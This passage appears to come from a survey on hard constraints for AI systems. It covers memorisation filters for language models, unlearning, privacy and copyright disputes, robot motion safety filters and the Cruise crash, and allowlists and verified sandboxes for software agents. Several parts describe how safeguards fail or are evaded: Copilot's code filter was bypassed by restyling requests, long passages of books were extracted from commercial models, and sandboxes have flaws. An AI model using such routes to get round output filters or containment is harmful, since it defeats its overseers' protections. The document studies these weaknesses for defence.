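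The app has changed since the newspaper's 2023 test. Mangalam (2026), in *Google Photos adds a quick toggle between AI and classic search*, reports that people who have opted into Ask Photos can now switch between results from Google's Gemini model and the ordinary search. So the newspaper's results don't show how a Gemini search handles a picture of a gorilla or of Alciné.

### Blocking every exact copy

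Language models memorise some of their training text and can reproduce it when a user supplies the beginning. This can expose a private address or the text of a copyrighted book. A natural remedy is to block any output that matches the training text word for word. In *Preventing Generation of Verbatim Memorization in Language Models*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) built a filter that does this while the model writes.

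Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether the last ten tokens, including the proposed one, match any sequence in a stored list from the training text. If they do, the filter sets the proposed token's probability to zero, as a grammar mask does in constrained decoding, and the model generates a different one. The training text was about 800 gigabytes, too much to search quickly at every step.

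The researchers therefore stored the sequences in a *Bloom filter*, a compact structure that can answer "have I seen this before?" without keeping the texts. It consists of a row of *m* bits that all start at 0, and *k* hash functions, each of which turns any text into a position in the row. To store a sequence, the software sets the bits at its *k* positions to 1. To look up a sequence, it checks the same positions. If any of them is 0, the software has certainly never stored that sequence. If all of them are 1, it has either stored the sequence or stored others that happened to set the same bits. After *n* stored sequences, the probability of a false alarm is roughly

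(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

With ten bits per stored sequence and seven hash functions, the software wrongly blocks about 0.8% of the sequences that are not stored, but it never misses one that is.

Ippolito and colleagues saved further space by leaving out sequences that occurred only once, since models memorise repeated text most readily. This reduced the filter from 40.5 gigabytes to 1.6. In the main experiments, they stored only sequences that occurred at least ten times. The guarantee covers only the stored sequences, although they describe the defence as perfect against exact copying. The broader claim that no exact copy comes out at all is a bridging assumption, which fails if the model has memorised a passage that the filter left out.

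### Near copies

Inexact copies were the bigger problem. The researchers tested the filter on GPT-Neo, a family of models whose training text is public, by giving each model 50 tokens of a training passage and comparing its next 50 with the original. The filter made the outputs much less similar to the originals at every model size, from 125 million to 6 billion parameters, but some were still copies that any reader would recognise.

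The models produced these near copies without any trick by the user. The filter may force only one change in every ten or so tokens, after which the model can return to the memorised passage. The model might write "&" for "and", misspell a word or change the punctuation. Many of the remaining near copies were lists of numbers.

In 2022, GitHub's Copilot, a tool that suggests program code, had an optional filter that blocked suggestions overlapping with public code by about 150 characters. The filter blocked a famous function from the video game *Quake* when researchers asked for it in the usual way, but they obtained it by making superficial changes to the style of the request. In other cases, Copilot's suggestions passed the filter because they differed slightly from the public code in capitals or spacing, even though nobody had asked for those changes.

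Ippolito and colleagues counted near copies using BLEU, which scores from 0 to 1 how many short word sequences two texts share, and set the threshold at 0.75. When the output was not filtered, they found up to twice as many memorised passages this way as by searching for exact matches. They warn that the threshold can count too many or too few, because a human reader might not regard every such output as a copy.

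Whether a near copy matters depends on what the filter is for. A filter does little for a publisher if the model can still output a novel with different punctuation. A software company may object strongly to copied code even when the variables have been renamed. But a near copy of a presidential speech harms nobody, and Ippolito and colleagues did not try to separate harmful copying from harmless quotation.

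The ten-token rule also misses short secrets. Suppose a model has memorised "For urgent appointments, ring Dr Patel at home on" followed by a telephone number. The filter can stop the model from reciting the whole sentence, but if the number takes only six tokens, the model can put it into a new sentence where no ten-token sequence matches. The operator could shorten the forbidden sequences, but at three tokens the filter would block phrases as common as "one of the".

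Later research has moved beyond exact matches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* addresses near copies, and Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered long, nearly exact passages of copyrighted books from four commercial models. They counted only long, continuous stretches of text so that chance resemblances would not inflate the result. Developers had added safeguards to such systems partly to prevent this kind of copying. The experiment tested whole systems, so it cannot by itself show how much of the failure was due to filters and how much to training, but it does show that users of commercial products could still extract long passages from memorised books.

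Ippolito and colleagues call exact-match filters "necessary but not sufficient", and in their tests the filter did reduce copying. An operator can easily block exact copies, which are the most obvious ones, but still cannot assure a customer that the model no longer reveals its training text.

### Suppressing an output and removing its source

Even a filter that caught every near copy would leave the memorised text inside the model. Researchers in *machine unlearning* originally wanted to remove such text. Much of their work began with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Bogen and colleagues distinguish two aims that "unlearning" now covers. *Removal* eliminates the influence of particular training data on the model's parameters, whereas *suppression* makes certain outputs less likely or keeps them from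 users.

Developers cannot look up one person's data in a model and delete it, as they could in a database. The surest way to remove the data is to train a new model without it, which is usually too expensive to do for each request. Most unlearning methods for generative models therefore only suppress the data, by training the model further, editing its parameters or putting a filter around it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, calls suppression the more pragmatic option, because true removal often means changing every parameter and may make the model less useful.

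Filtering material out of a model's outputs is a poor substitute for removing it from the model if someone can use the model without the filter. For instance, the developer of an open-weight model cannot control how its outputs are filtered once someone runs it on their own computer. Ahmed and colleagues report that earlier researchers could easily extract long parts of some books from such models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

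Removing content from a model's training data does not guarantee that it stays out of the model's output either. Bogen and colleagues describe CommonCanvas, an image model whose developers trained it without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It could still draw him because he appeared in personal photographs in the training set. A model that was not trained on someone's medical records may also correctly infer an illness from the records of similar people and the details in a user's prompt.

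To prevent pictures of Mickey Mouse, a developer would therefore need a filter even after retraining, and the filter would have to recognise Mickey Mouse. The system would still hold the information that had been removed from the model. This is acceptable if the purpose is to stop users from receiving the pictures. If a law requires the company to stop holding the information at all, the filter may be part of the problem, as it was when the hotel's filter contained the door code.

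### Whether blocking a false statement corrects it

The Vienna-based privacy organisation noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI over inaccurate personal data. Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and companies must take every reasonable step to erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay. The dispute is over whether a company meets this requirement if it prevents users from seeing a false statement but cannot change whatever in the model produces it.

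The first complaint, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date and could only block data on certain prompts. noyb accepts that blocking may limit the damage, but argues that the GDPR applies to data inside a company's systems as much as to data it shares, so OpenAI had hidden the error without correcting it.

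The second complaint began when Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year sentence. The story was false, but it included his real home town and the right number of sons. noyb (2025) complained to the Norwegian data protection authority, asking it to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model to give accurate results about Holmen. It also suggested a fine.

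OpenAI has since let ChatGPT search the web when users ask about people, and noyb acknowledges that it no longer calls Holmen a murderer. OpenAI told the BBC that the case concerned an earlier version (*Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*). The change may address most of what matters to Holmen, who feared that somebody would read the story and believe it. noyb replies that the incorrect data may still be in the model, and that Holmen cannot be sure it is gone unless OpenAI retrains the whole model.

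That reply assumes that the model contains a false record to find. *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (Jansen and Meyerdierks, 2026) describes such statements as new information that the model generates, not as copies of errors in its training data. If that is right, the model may never have stored a sentence about a murder, and only had a tendency to produce one when somebody typed Holmen's name. Retraining without his data would not reliably fix this, since a model can generate a false claim that someone committed a crime even if it has no data about them.

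The complaint can survive this objection because noyb also argues that the output was inaccurate personal data, wherever it came from. Jansen and Meyerdierks think the harder question is whether every invented statement about a real person counts as personal data. Their answer depends on whether the statement looks like fiction or fact. ChatGPT presented the story about Holmen as fact, with a place, a date and a prison sentence.

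noyb's argument is also in some tension with the remedy it requests. Fine-tuning a model to stop telling a false story is what Bogen and colleagues call suppression, because it makes the output less likely without guaranteeing that the false data have been removed from the model. Unlike blocking Holmen's name, it would still let users get true answers about him. But if hiding false data is unlawful whenever the data remain in the model, fine-tuning might not be enough either.

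Neither complaint has produced a decision. noyb's case page, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, lists the first as pending. Its last entry dates from January 2025, when the Irish Data Protection Commission passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit. The same commission was handling Holmen's case in October 2026, according to Jansen and Meyerdierks.

### Whether a copy inside the model infringes copyright

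A German court has ruled on a similar question in copyright law, but the ruling is not final. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. It argued that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple requests.

On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely agreed. It found two acts of copying, one when the model memorised the lyrics and another when the chatbot delivered them to a user (Meese, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, 2025). European law allows some copying for text and data mining, but the court held that this exception covers assembling the training data, not the memorisation that follows. It granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information and damages. It rejected the claim that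 OpenAI had violated personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to the wrong people (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025).

The court reasoned that if simple requests reliably produce a song's lyrics, the model must have memorised them in some reproducible form, and that copyright law does not require a copy to be readable as text. AI companies usually reply that their models learn from works without storing them. The parameters that produce a lyric also produce millions of other sentences, and the model contains no file of the song.

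The same court rejected that reply again in July 2026, when GEMA won most of its case against Suno, a company that generates music with AI, over six songs including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte*, the presiding judge, Elke Schwager, argued that songs go into training and come out recognisable, so their copyright cannot disappear along the way. The newspaper also reports that a British court ruled the other way in 2025, in a case brought by the picture agency Getty Images. That court found that the AI models had learned from the photographs but had not stored them.

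How much legal protection an output filter gives depends on whether the model itself contains a copy of the lyrics. A filter that stops every recognisable lyric prevents infringement through the output, but if the model also contains a copy, as the Munich court held, that copy still infringes. According to *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the order against OpenAI covers both reproducing the lyrics and storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A filter might prevent the reproduction, but to comply with the order on storage, OpenAI would have to obtain a licence, remove the lyrics from its models or run those models outside Germany.

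OpenAI could object that a copy nobody can read does not harm the songwriter. This is a reasonable argument if copyright exists to protect sales, because a fan who cannot get the lyrics from ChatGPT has to look elsewhere. GEMA can answer that the company has still used the songs to build a commercial product without paying for them, and that a filter doesn't change this. Filtering also makes it harder to prove that the copy exists, since GEMA's evidence came from the chatbot's replies.

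American law may give developers a stronger reason to rely on filters. Bogen and colleagues explain that training on copyrighted works may qualify as fair use, depending on the facts, but that courts are less likely to excuse an output that is substantially similar to a protected work. However, courts judge substantial similarity case by case, and no formula can replace that judgement. A filter for exact matches would catch a lyric copied word for word but could miss one with a few words changed, even if a court would treat both as infringements.

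OpenAI's appeal to the Higher Regional Court in Munich was still pending on 31 July 2026, as *KI-Urteil* (2026) reported, and the judgment against Suno was not final either.

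## Bounded controllers and motion safety filters in robots

Hard constraints on a robot usually limit how it moves. The simplest is a bounded controller, such as the delivery robot's speed cap. A speed cap is normally meant to prevent harmful collisions, but the stated property covers only the robot's speed, not the position of anything it might hit.

### What a limit on commands leaves open

Suppose the delivery robot has a speed cap of 2 m/s and can brake at up to 1 m/s². A robot that travels at speed *v* and brakes at a constant rate *b* stops after a distance of

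v² / 2b

which here is 2 metres. If the robot's sensors first detect a suitcase on the pavement at 1.5 metres, the robot can brake as hard as possible and still hit the suitcase at √(2² − 2 × 1 × 1.5) = 1 m/s. Every command stays inside its limit.

The cap prevents such collisions only if the robot always detects obstacles from at least 2 metres away. If its sensors detect obstacles only within 1.5 metres, the engineer can lower the cap to about 1.7 m/s, or to about 1.5 m/s if the robot takes 0.2 seconds to react. Even the lower cap is calculated for an obstacle that stays still. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, notes that the surroundings keep changing while a robot senses and computes, so a well-chosen target can be out of date before the robot acts on it. A child running towards the robot at 2 m/s, for example, could cover more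 than 3 metres in the time the robot needs to stop.

At 1.5 metres and 2 m/s, the robot can no longer avoid a collision, but it would still pass a check of its distance from the nearest obstacle because it has not touched anything. Robotics researchers call this an *inevitable collision state*, as Derajić (2026) explains in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*. To keep a robot out of such states, a constraint has to depend on distance and speed together.

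### How a control barrier function works

A *motion safety filter* sits between the controller and the motors and changes commands so that the robot's state stays inside a chosen safe set. The state, written x, is a list of quantities such as position and speed. The engineer describes the safe set with a function h(x) that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the delivery robot, with distance *d* to the obstacle and speed *v* towards it, a suitable function is

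h = d − v²/2

in metres and seconds. This is the distance that would be left if the robot braked fully from now on. At 4 metres and 2 m/s, h is 2. At 1.5 metres and 2 m/s, it is −0.5, so the robot is already outside the safe set.

The function h is a *control barrier function* if the robot always has a command available that satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −γh

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. This condition lets h fall quickly when it is large, more slowly near the boundary, and not at all at zero. Since the robot moves continuously, h would have to pass through zero to become negative, and at zero the condition stops it from falling. More exactly, the condition implies that h(t) ≥ h(0)e^(−γt), so a robot that starts inside the safe set may approach the boundary but never crosses it.

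For the delivery robot, the distance shrinks at rate *v* and the speed changes at the commanded acceleration *a*, so dh/dt = −v − va. The condition then becomes

a ≤ −1 + γh/v

With γ = 1, a robot travelling at 2 m/s at a distance of 4 metres may hold its speed but not increase it. At 3 metres it has to brake at 0.5 m/s² or more, and at 2 metres it has to brake fully. The filter passes on any request that meets the condition and replaces any other with the nearest command that does. Full braking meets the condition whenever h is at least zero, so the filter always has a valid command to send.

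This is a much stronger guarantee than a speed cap gives, because it covers the robot's position, but it still depends on the sensors. If the robot first detects the suitcase at 1.5 metres, it starts outside the safe set and the guarantee does not apply. The theorem also assumes that the filter receives the true distance and speed and that the brakes work as the model predicts. If wet pavement reduces braking to 0.5 m/s², the stopping distance doubles and the filter would brake too late.

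A suitable h is easy to find for a robot on a straight line, but *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) notes that finding one is hard for systems with many state variables and limited motors. An h based only on distance would not work even for the delivery robot, because it might require stronger braking than the brakes can deliver. Engineers can compute the right safe set numerically, but Derajić reports that this takes seconds to minutes even for robots with only a few state variables. That is too slow for a robot that discovers obstacles as it drives.

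Derajić therefore trains neural networks on solutions computed in advance. Each network learns only a non-negative correction, which the software subtracts from the measured distance to the nearest obstacle, so the resulting safe set cannot include a position inside a detected obstacle, however wrong the network is. But the correction also has to exclude states in which a collision is inevitable, and its accuracy depends on training. If the network wrongly returned zero, the safe set would include the robot at 1.5 metres and 2 m/s.

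Engineers can rely less on predictions by assuming the worst about how nearby people might move. In a dense crowd, a robot designed this way may have no permitted way forward and stop, which researchers call the *freezing robot problem*. It then behaves like the do-nothing system, and if it stops in a doorway, it may block people's way out.

### When the filter destabilises the rest of the system

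A filter with a valid barrier function can also cause a failure that would not have happened without it. Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, demonstrate this on a system with three state variables and one command, u. In the standard notation for linear systems, it is dx/dt = Ax + Bu, with

A = [0 1 0; 0 0 0; 3 1 a] and B = [0; 1; 0]

where semicolons separate the rows and *a* is a fixed number that differs between versions of the system. Written out, the equations are

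dx₁/dt = x₂

dx₂/dt = u

dx₃/dt = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃

One can think of x₁ as a position, x₂ as its velocity and u as a commanded acceleration. The third variable, x₃, is another quantity that the motion affects. The safety requirement is that x₁ never becomes negative, so the researchers chose h = x₁.

The command affects x₁ only through x₂, so the filter applies the barrier condition in two stages. It replaces any requested command below −6x₁ − 5x₂, which keeps both x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂ from becoming negative. The unfiltered controller, a standard design, brings all three variables to a steady target whether *a* is −1 or 1.

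With a = −1, the filter makes only slight changes, and the system still reaches its target. With a = 1, x₁ stays nonnegative as guaranteed, but x₃ grows without bound. The third equation contains the term 3x₁ + x₂, which is the sum of x₁ and 2x₁ + x₂. The filter keeps both of these nonnegative, so dx₃/dt is always at least x₃. Once x₃ is positive, it grows at least as fast as eᵗ, a factor of about 22,000 in ten units of time. The unfiltered controller can bring x₃ back down by making 3x₁ + x₂ negative for a while, but the filter prevents this.

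In the simulation, the controller kept x₁ nonnegative without the filter. The filter still intervened because x₁ was falling towards zero faster than the barrier condition permits, and this intervention caused the only failure in that run.

A less cautious filter would not always help, because with a = 1 the requirement itself can conflict with keeping x₃ bounded. Subtracting the first equation from the third gives

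d(x₃ − x₁)/dt = (x₃ − x₁) + 4x₁

If x₁ never becomes negative, the gap between x₃ and x₁ grows exponentially once it is positive. So if x₃ starts above x₁, no controller can both keep x₁ nonnegative and keep x₃ bounded. An engineer who requires x₁ to stay nonnegative in that case may not realise that the requirement makes x₃ grow without bound.

Choi and colleagues also simulated a more familiar system, a cart that balances a pole. The filter had to keep the pole within 60 degrees of upright. The filter did so, but the cart kept drifting and would eventually have hit the end of a real track.

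They propose a test that engineers can apply before installing a filter. They call the part of the state that h does not describe the *internal state*, which is x₃ in the linear example. For linear systems with one command, the test requires the internal state to settle down by itself, which in the example means that *a* must be negative. If it does not settle, they conclude that the designer must not use this filter.

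For nonlinear systems the condition is less strict and requires only that some feedback rule can settle the internal state while obeying the barrier condition. Choi and colleagues prove that all the state variables can stay bounded if the settling effect is strong enough and γ large enough. In the cart simulation, a controller designed for this purpose still let the cart drift when γ was 2 but stopped the drift when γ was 10.

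The theorem shows that a suitable controller exists, but not that every controller will be safe behind the filter. An operator who wants to rely on the filter to make a learned policy safe would therefore have to add a second condition for the internal state. Choi and colleagues did this in the linear example with a = 1 by adding a second command that acts directly on x₃. The new filter kept x₁ nonnegative and x₃ bounded. However, they assume that commands can be as large as necessary, and they acknowledge that the limits of real motors could make it impossible to stabilise the internal state.

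### Hazards that depend on what an object is

An engineer can add a missing variable to the safe set only after recognising that it matters. Recognising this is especially hard for household robots, because the danger often depends on what the objects are. A filter that only avoids collisions will let a robot carry a cup of coffee 30 centimetres above a laptop, although a spill could destroy the laptop.

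*Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (Sosa Guzmán, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to infer such hazards from the scene. The system gives a photograph and the task to a vision-language model, which first determines whether the robot should refuse the task, as it should if asked to put a metal cup in a microwave. If the task is acceptable, the model identifies pairs of objects that could be dangerous together, such as a cup and a laptop, and a spatial relation to avoid, such as "above". Other software finds the laptop in the image, uses depth measurements to locate it in space, and marks a column of air above it as forbidden. A filter then steers the cup around that column, using a method called obstacle modulation instead of a control barrier function.

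The researchers compared this system with plain obstacle avoidance on a simulated arm. Three scenes contained a hazard and three were harmless variants, such as one where the arm moved a cube instead of a cup.

| Scene | Obstacle avoidance: completed | Obstacle avoidance: completed without hazard | Inferred hazards: completed | Inferred hazards: completed without hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee cup near a laptop | 40.0% | 10.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% |
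| Drawer near a plant | 100% | 0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| Raw steak that may drip | 100% | 0% | 75.8% | 57.6% |
| Three harmless scenes, average | 100% | 100% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| All six scenes, average | 90.0% | 51.7% | 89.4% | 81.4% |

The overall averages understate the benefit because half the scenes had no hazard to avoid. In the three hazardous scenes, the share of runs that completed the task safely rose from about 3% to about 66%. The arm completed almost as many tasks overall, although it moved the steak less often. In a test on a real arm, with five runs per scene, safe completion rose from 20% to 100% for the coffee and from 20% to 80% for the steak.

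The guarantee, however, now depends on how the vision-language model interprets the scene. The filter can only keep the cup out of regions the software has marked. If the model does not recognise the danger to the laptop, the software marks no region above it. The cup can then pass over the laptop without entering a forbidden region, and a log of the filter's interventions would show nothing wrong.

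Such misses are not rare. The researchers used GPT-4o, a relatively old model, partly because of its cost. In a preliminary test, it missed 7.5% of the hazards when it had to report them through the system's fixed set of functions, and 25.0% when it answered an ordinary prompt. GPT-6 missed 3.8% with the functions. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the functions, missing 23.6% of hazards, compared with only 0.7% with the ordinary prompt. A structured format can therefore cause a model to miss a danger it would otherwise have reported.

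A better model would not remove all the risk. In the hazardous scenes, the arm completed the task but entered a danger zone in about 16% of runs, roughly twice GPT-4o's miss rate in the preliminary test. The two tests are not directly comparable, but the difference suggests that some violations came from later steps, such as locating the objects or steering around them. The system also uses a single image taken at the start, so it would not protect a laptop that someone put down while the arm was moving. It can express only five spatial relations, none of which covers hazards that grow with time, such as a pan left on a hot stove.

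A programmer could write a fixed rule against carrying liquids over electronics, but the robot would still have to recognise both. A lid on the cup would protect the laptop from most spills without any recognition. Such physical changes, where possible, are usually more dependable than a filter that has to understand the scene. But a household robot will meet too many hazards for engineers to handle them all this way, and the experiment shows that a filter that can misread the scene can still prevent many accidents that plain obstacle avoidance permits.

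### Force limits and sharp tools

Industrial robots traditionally work behind fences, which protect people without anyone having to predict the robot's behaviour. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification published in 2016, set out conditions under which people and robots can share a workspace without a fence. Two of its methods replace the fence with limits on the robot's motion or force. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates much of the specification.

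One method is *speed and separation monitoring*, in which the robot slows down or stops before a person gets too close. The required distance depends on how far both can move before the robot stops. Engineers commonly assume that a person approaches at 1.6 m/s. If a robot arm moving at 1 m/s takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.3 seconds to stop, the person covers 0.64 metres in that time and the arm about 0.25. The robot has to start reacting when the person is about 0.9 metres away, plus a margin for measurement errors. Somebody who runs or trips towards the arm may exceed the assumed speed and reach it while it is still moving.

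The other method, *power and force limiting*, allows contact but restricts how hard the robot can press or strike. ISO/TS 15066 gives separate limits for different parts of the body, based largely on when contact begins to hurt. The force limit for a hand trapped against a surface is 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms. A *compliant* arm, which yields when it meets resistance, can be built to stay below this limit whatever its learned policy commands.

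A robot arm could stab someone with a sharp tool while staying within its force limit, because injury also depends on pressure, which is force divided by contact area. A force of 140 newtons produces 14 newtons per square centimetre when spread over a padded surface of 10 square centimetres, but 14,000 on a tip of one square millimetre. The specification's pressure limit for the back of the hand is around 200 newtons per square centimetre. Even a gentle push of 10 newtons on that tip would produce about five times the limit.

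The standards limit pressure as well as force, and they require a risk assessment of the whole application, including the tool, the workpiece and the surroundings. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 accordingly refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots. It is a mistake to treat an arm's certified force limit as proof that every job done with the arm is safe. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines robot safety more broadly than avoiding collisions and keeping forces below a threshold.

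This mistake is easier to make when a learned policy chooses what to pick up. In a factory, an engineer can assess an arm with a particular gripper and part. A kitchen robot with soft, rounded fingers may pass a similar assessment and then pick up a knife to clear the table. The force limit still holds, but the bridging assumption that only soft surfaces will touch people is now false. The engineer could assess the robot with every object it is likely to hold, or keep it away from people whenever it holds something it has not identified as blunt. The second rule again depends on recognition, but it defaults to caution when the robot cannot identify an object.

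### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Pulling over was meant to reduce risk after a collision. The manoeuvre raises the same problem as a barrier filter, although it was not one, because a safety rule overrode ordinary driving on the basis of the software's model of the world.

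A filing by Cruise (2024) with the California Public Utilities Commission includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired. A human driver in the lane next to a Cruise car first struck a woman at about 35 km/h and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car hit her at about 30 km/h, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. Less than a tenth of a second later it set off again and dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h before its final stop.

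According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software's response to collisions was meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stay where it was, depending on who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

According to Exponent, the software misclassified the impact as a side collision. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side collision required the car to stop at the edge of the outermost lane. Although the car was already in that lane, its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so the software rejected the position and moved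 the car forward.

The bridging assumption, that nobody is in front of or under the car when the software reports a side collision, was false. Had it been true, pulling over might well have reduced the danger. Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The software applied its rule to a false description of the scene.

A motion safety filter using the same description would probably not have helped. After the impact, the software no longer tracked the woman as a pedestrian, although a camera on the left side showed her lower legs throughout. A filter that measured the distance to tracked pedestrians would not have stopped the car for her. A speed cap would not have kept her safe either, since dragging someone is dangerous even at walking pace.

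A much simpler check ended the dragging. The pedestrian's legs made the left rear wheel slip, so its rotation no longer matched that of the other wheels. The software treated the mismatch as a vehicle fault and stopped the car. Koopman (2024) reports in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 30 metres. The check worked without recognising a person because it relied on a direct physical effect of the accident.

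Koopman also criticises the term "minimal risk condition", which the industry uses for the state that such manoeuvres are meant to reach. The term means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which is not necessarily the option with the least risk for everyone nearby. The Cruise car came to a stable stop with the woman trapped underneath it.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 vehicles and developed an update that it said would have kept the car still after this collision. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had ceased operations (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2025).

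Koopman recommends a stricter rule. Before a car moves again after a collision, it should be clear where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone who might be underneath, and the car should wait briefly for help from a remote operator. Cruise's operators connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already moving. If the car had been required to wait for their permission, its software would only have needed to detect the collision, not work out where the woman was. The operators would still have had to judge the scene correctly from the car's cameras.

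Waiting can cause problems too. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests that this may have influenced the decision to make them pull over by themselves. A stationary car may also be in danger, like the robotaxi stranded on the San Diego trolley tracks, so an engineer who adopts the stricter rule has to decide what the car should do if no operator answers.

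## Action allowlists and sandboxes for software agents

The Cruise car's software had to infer from sensor readings where a person was. Checking a software agent is easier because the agent acts only through tool calls, and other software can read each one before it runs. Engineers can therefore specify exactly which calls an agent may make, although they may still find it hard to say which of those calls are safe.

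### How an action reaches the world

Suppose an accountancy firm uses an agent to tell clients how much tax they owe. The model inside the agent only writes text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, which consists of a tool's name and its *arguments*, the details that the tool needs:

send_email(to = "Anna Berg", text = "You owe 4,210 euros for 2025.")

The *agent framework*, an ordinary program that surrounds the model, reads each call the model writes and determines whether to run it. It then gives the result to the model, which writes its next call.

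Engineers can restrict an agent's tool use at several points. The framework can refuse any tool that is not on the allowlist, and it can check the arguments, for example to confirm that a message's recipient is a client. Each tool also runs under an account whose *permissions* determine which files and services the tool can use. If the file-reading tool's account can open the payroll, only the argument check keeps the agent out of it.

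An allowlist blocks calls to unlisted tools, but it does not make the listed tools work properly. If a permitted PDF converter has a fault that deletes other files, the allowlist does not prevent the deletion, because the call itself is permitted. A sandbox can limit the damage because it confines the whole process, so the converter can delete only the files it can reach. But a sandbox that permits a connection to the mail server usually does not stop the agent from sending an incorrect email.

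Sandboxes have faults too. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) notes that engineers audit the usual sandboxes but do not formally prove them correct. It cites a recently disclosed flaw that had existed for nearly a decade in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on which many sandboxes depend.

### Harmless actions that cause harm together

Suppose an accountancy firm has 200 clients, and its allowlist lets an agent read any client's file and write to any client's address. A client named Anna Berg asks what she owes. The agent mistakenly opens the file of another client, Anne Berg, and sends Anna the figures, which reveal Anne's income. Both calls pass the checks. Nobody attacked the system, and the agent needs both tools for its job. The allowlist permits 200 × 200 = 40,000 combinations of file and recipient, but only the 200 that match a client with their own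 file are correct.

Checking each call separately cannot reliably catch this mistake, because the email contains the figures but may not show whose they are. The framework could instead record whose file the agent has opened and block emails to anyone else. Schneider's monitors can enforce this kind of rule. But the rule would also stop the agent from writing to either woman after it had opened both files, so the firm would have to start a new session for each client.

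Alternatively, the firm could replace both tools with a single one, send_statement(client), which takes the figures and the address from the same record. The agent then cannot pair one client's figures with another client's address. If it chooses the wrong client, that client receives her own statement, which is a nuisance but not a breach of privacy. The firm still has to assume that the addresses in its records are correct.

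Both remedies require someone to think of the dangerous combination first. *No Attack Required* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a less obvious example from document software. An agent may be allowed both to let an outside collaborator edit a document and to publish a document. If it does both to the same document, the outsider can make changes that the public sees immediately. An agent with 20 tools can make 400 different sequences of two calls and 8,000 of three, not counting different arguments, so engineers cannot expect to examine them all by hand.

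### A proof for every action the model can emit

A mathematical proof can cover all those sequences at once. Moon and Varshney propose *containment verification*, which proves that an agent framework enforces a policy whatever the model does. They compare it to the control rods of a nuclear reactor, which drop by gravity when active control is lost.

The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. In the Dafny program, the model is a procedure with no body. The program specifies the type of value the procedure returns but not how that value is chosen, so the proof must hold for every possible action. Verification researchers call this *havoc* semantics. The proof therefore applies equally to a well-behaved model, a malicious one and a random number generator.

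At each step, the framework is in a state s, which might include a list of the files it has read. The model emits an action a. The framework then produces an event e, such as reading a file, and moves to a new state s′. If the framework rejects the action, e has no outside effect. The policy Π(s, a, e, s′) is true when the step is acceptable.

The theorem relates a short abstract model of the framework, with its own policy Π*, to a detailed model of the implementation, with policy Π. It has two premises:

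1. Whatever sequence of actions arrives, every step of the abstract model satisfies Π*.
2. The implementation *refines* the abstract model. The two start in matching states, and the abstract model can match every step of the implementation with a step that has the same action, a matching event and a matching new state. Whenever the abstract step satisfies Π*, the matching step of the implementation satisfies Π.

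It follows that

Π(sᵢ, aᵢ, eᵢ, sᵢ₊₁) for every step i and every sequence of actions a₀, a₁, a₂, … in A

where A is the set of all actions that the interface can express. To prove this, take any run of the implementation. The second premise supplies a matching run of the abstract model, one step at a time, with the same actions. By the first premise, every step of that run satisfies Π*, so every step of the original run satisfies Π.

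Moon and Varshney applied the method to PocketFlow, a deliberately small agent framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. Their policy lets the agent read files only inside a chosen workspace folder, call only tools on an allowlist, and continue only up to a fixed number of steps. Dafny checked each part of the proof in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds. The researchers then compiled the verified program to Python and fed it both permitted and forbidden actions, and it recorded only permitted events.

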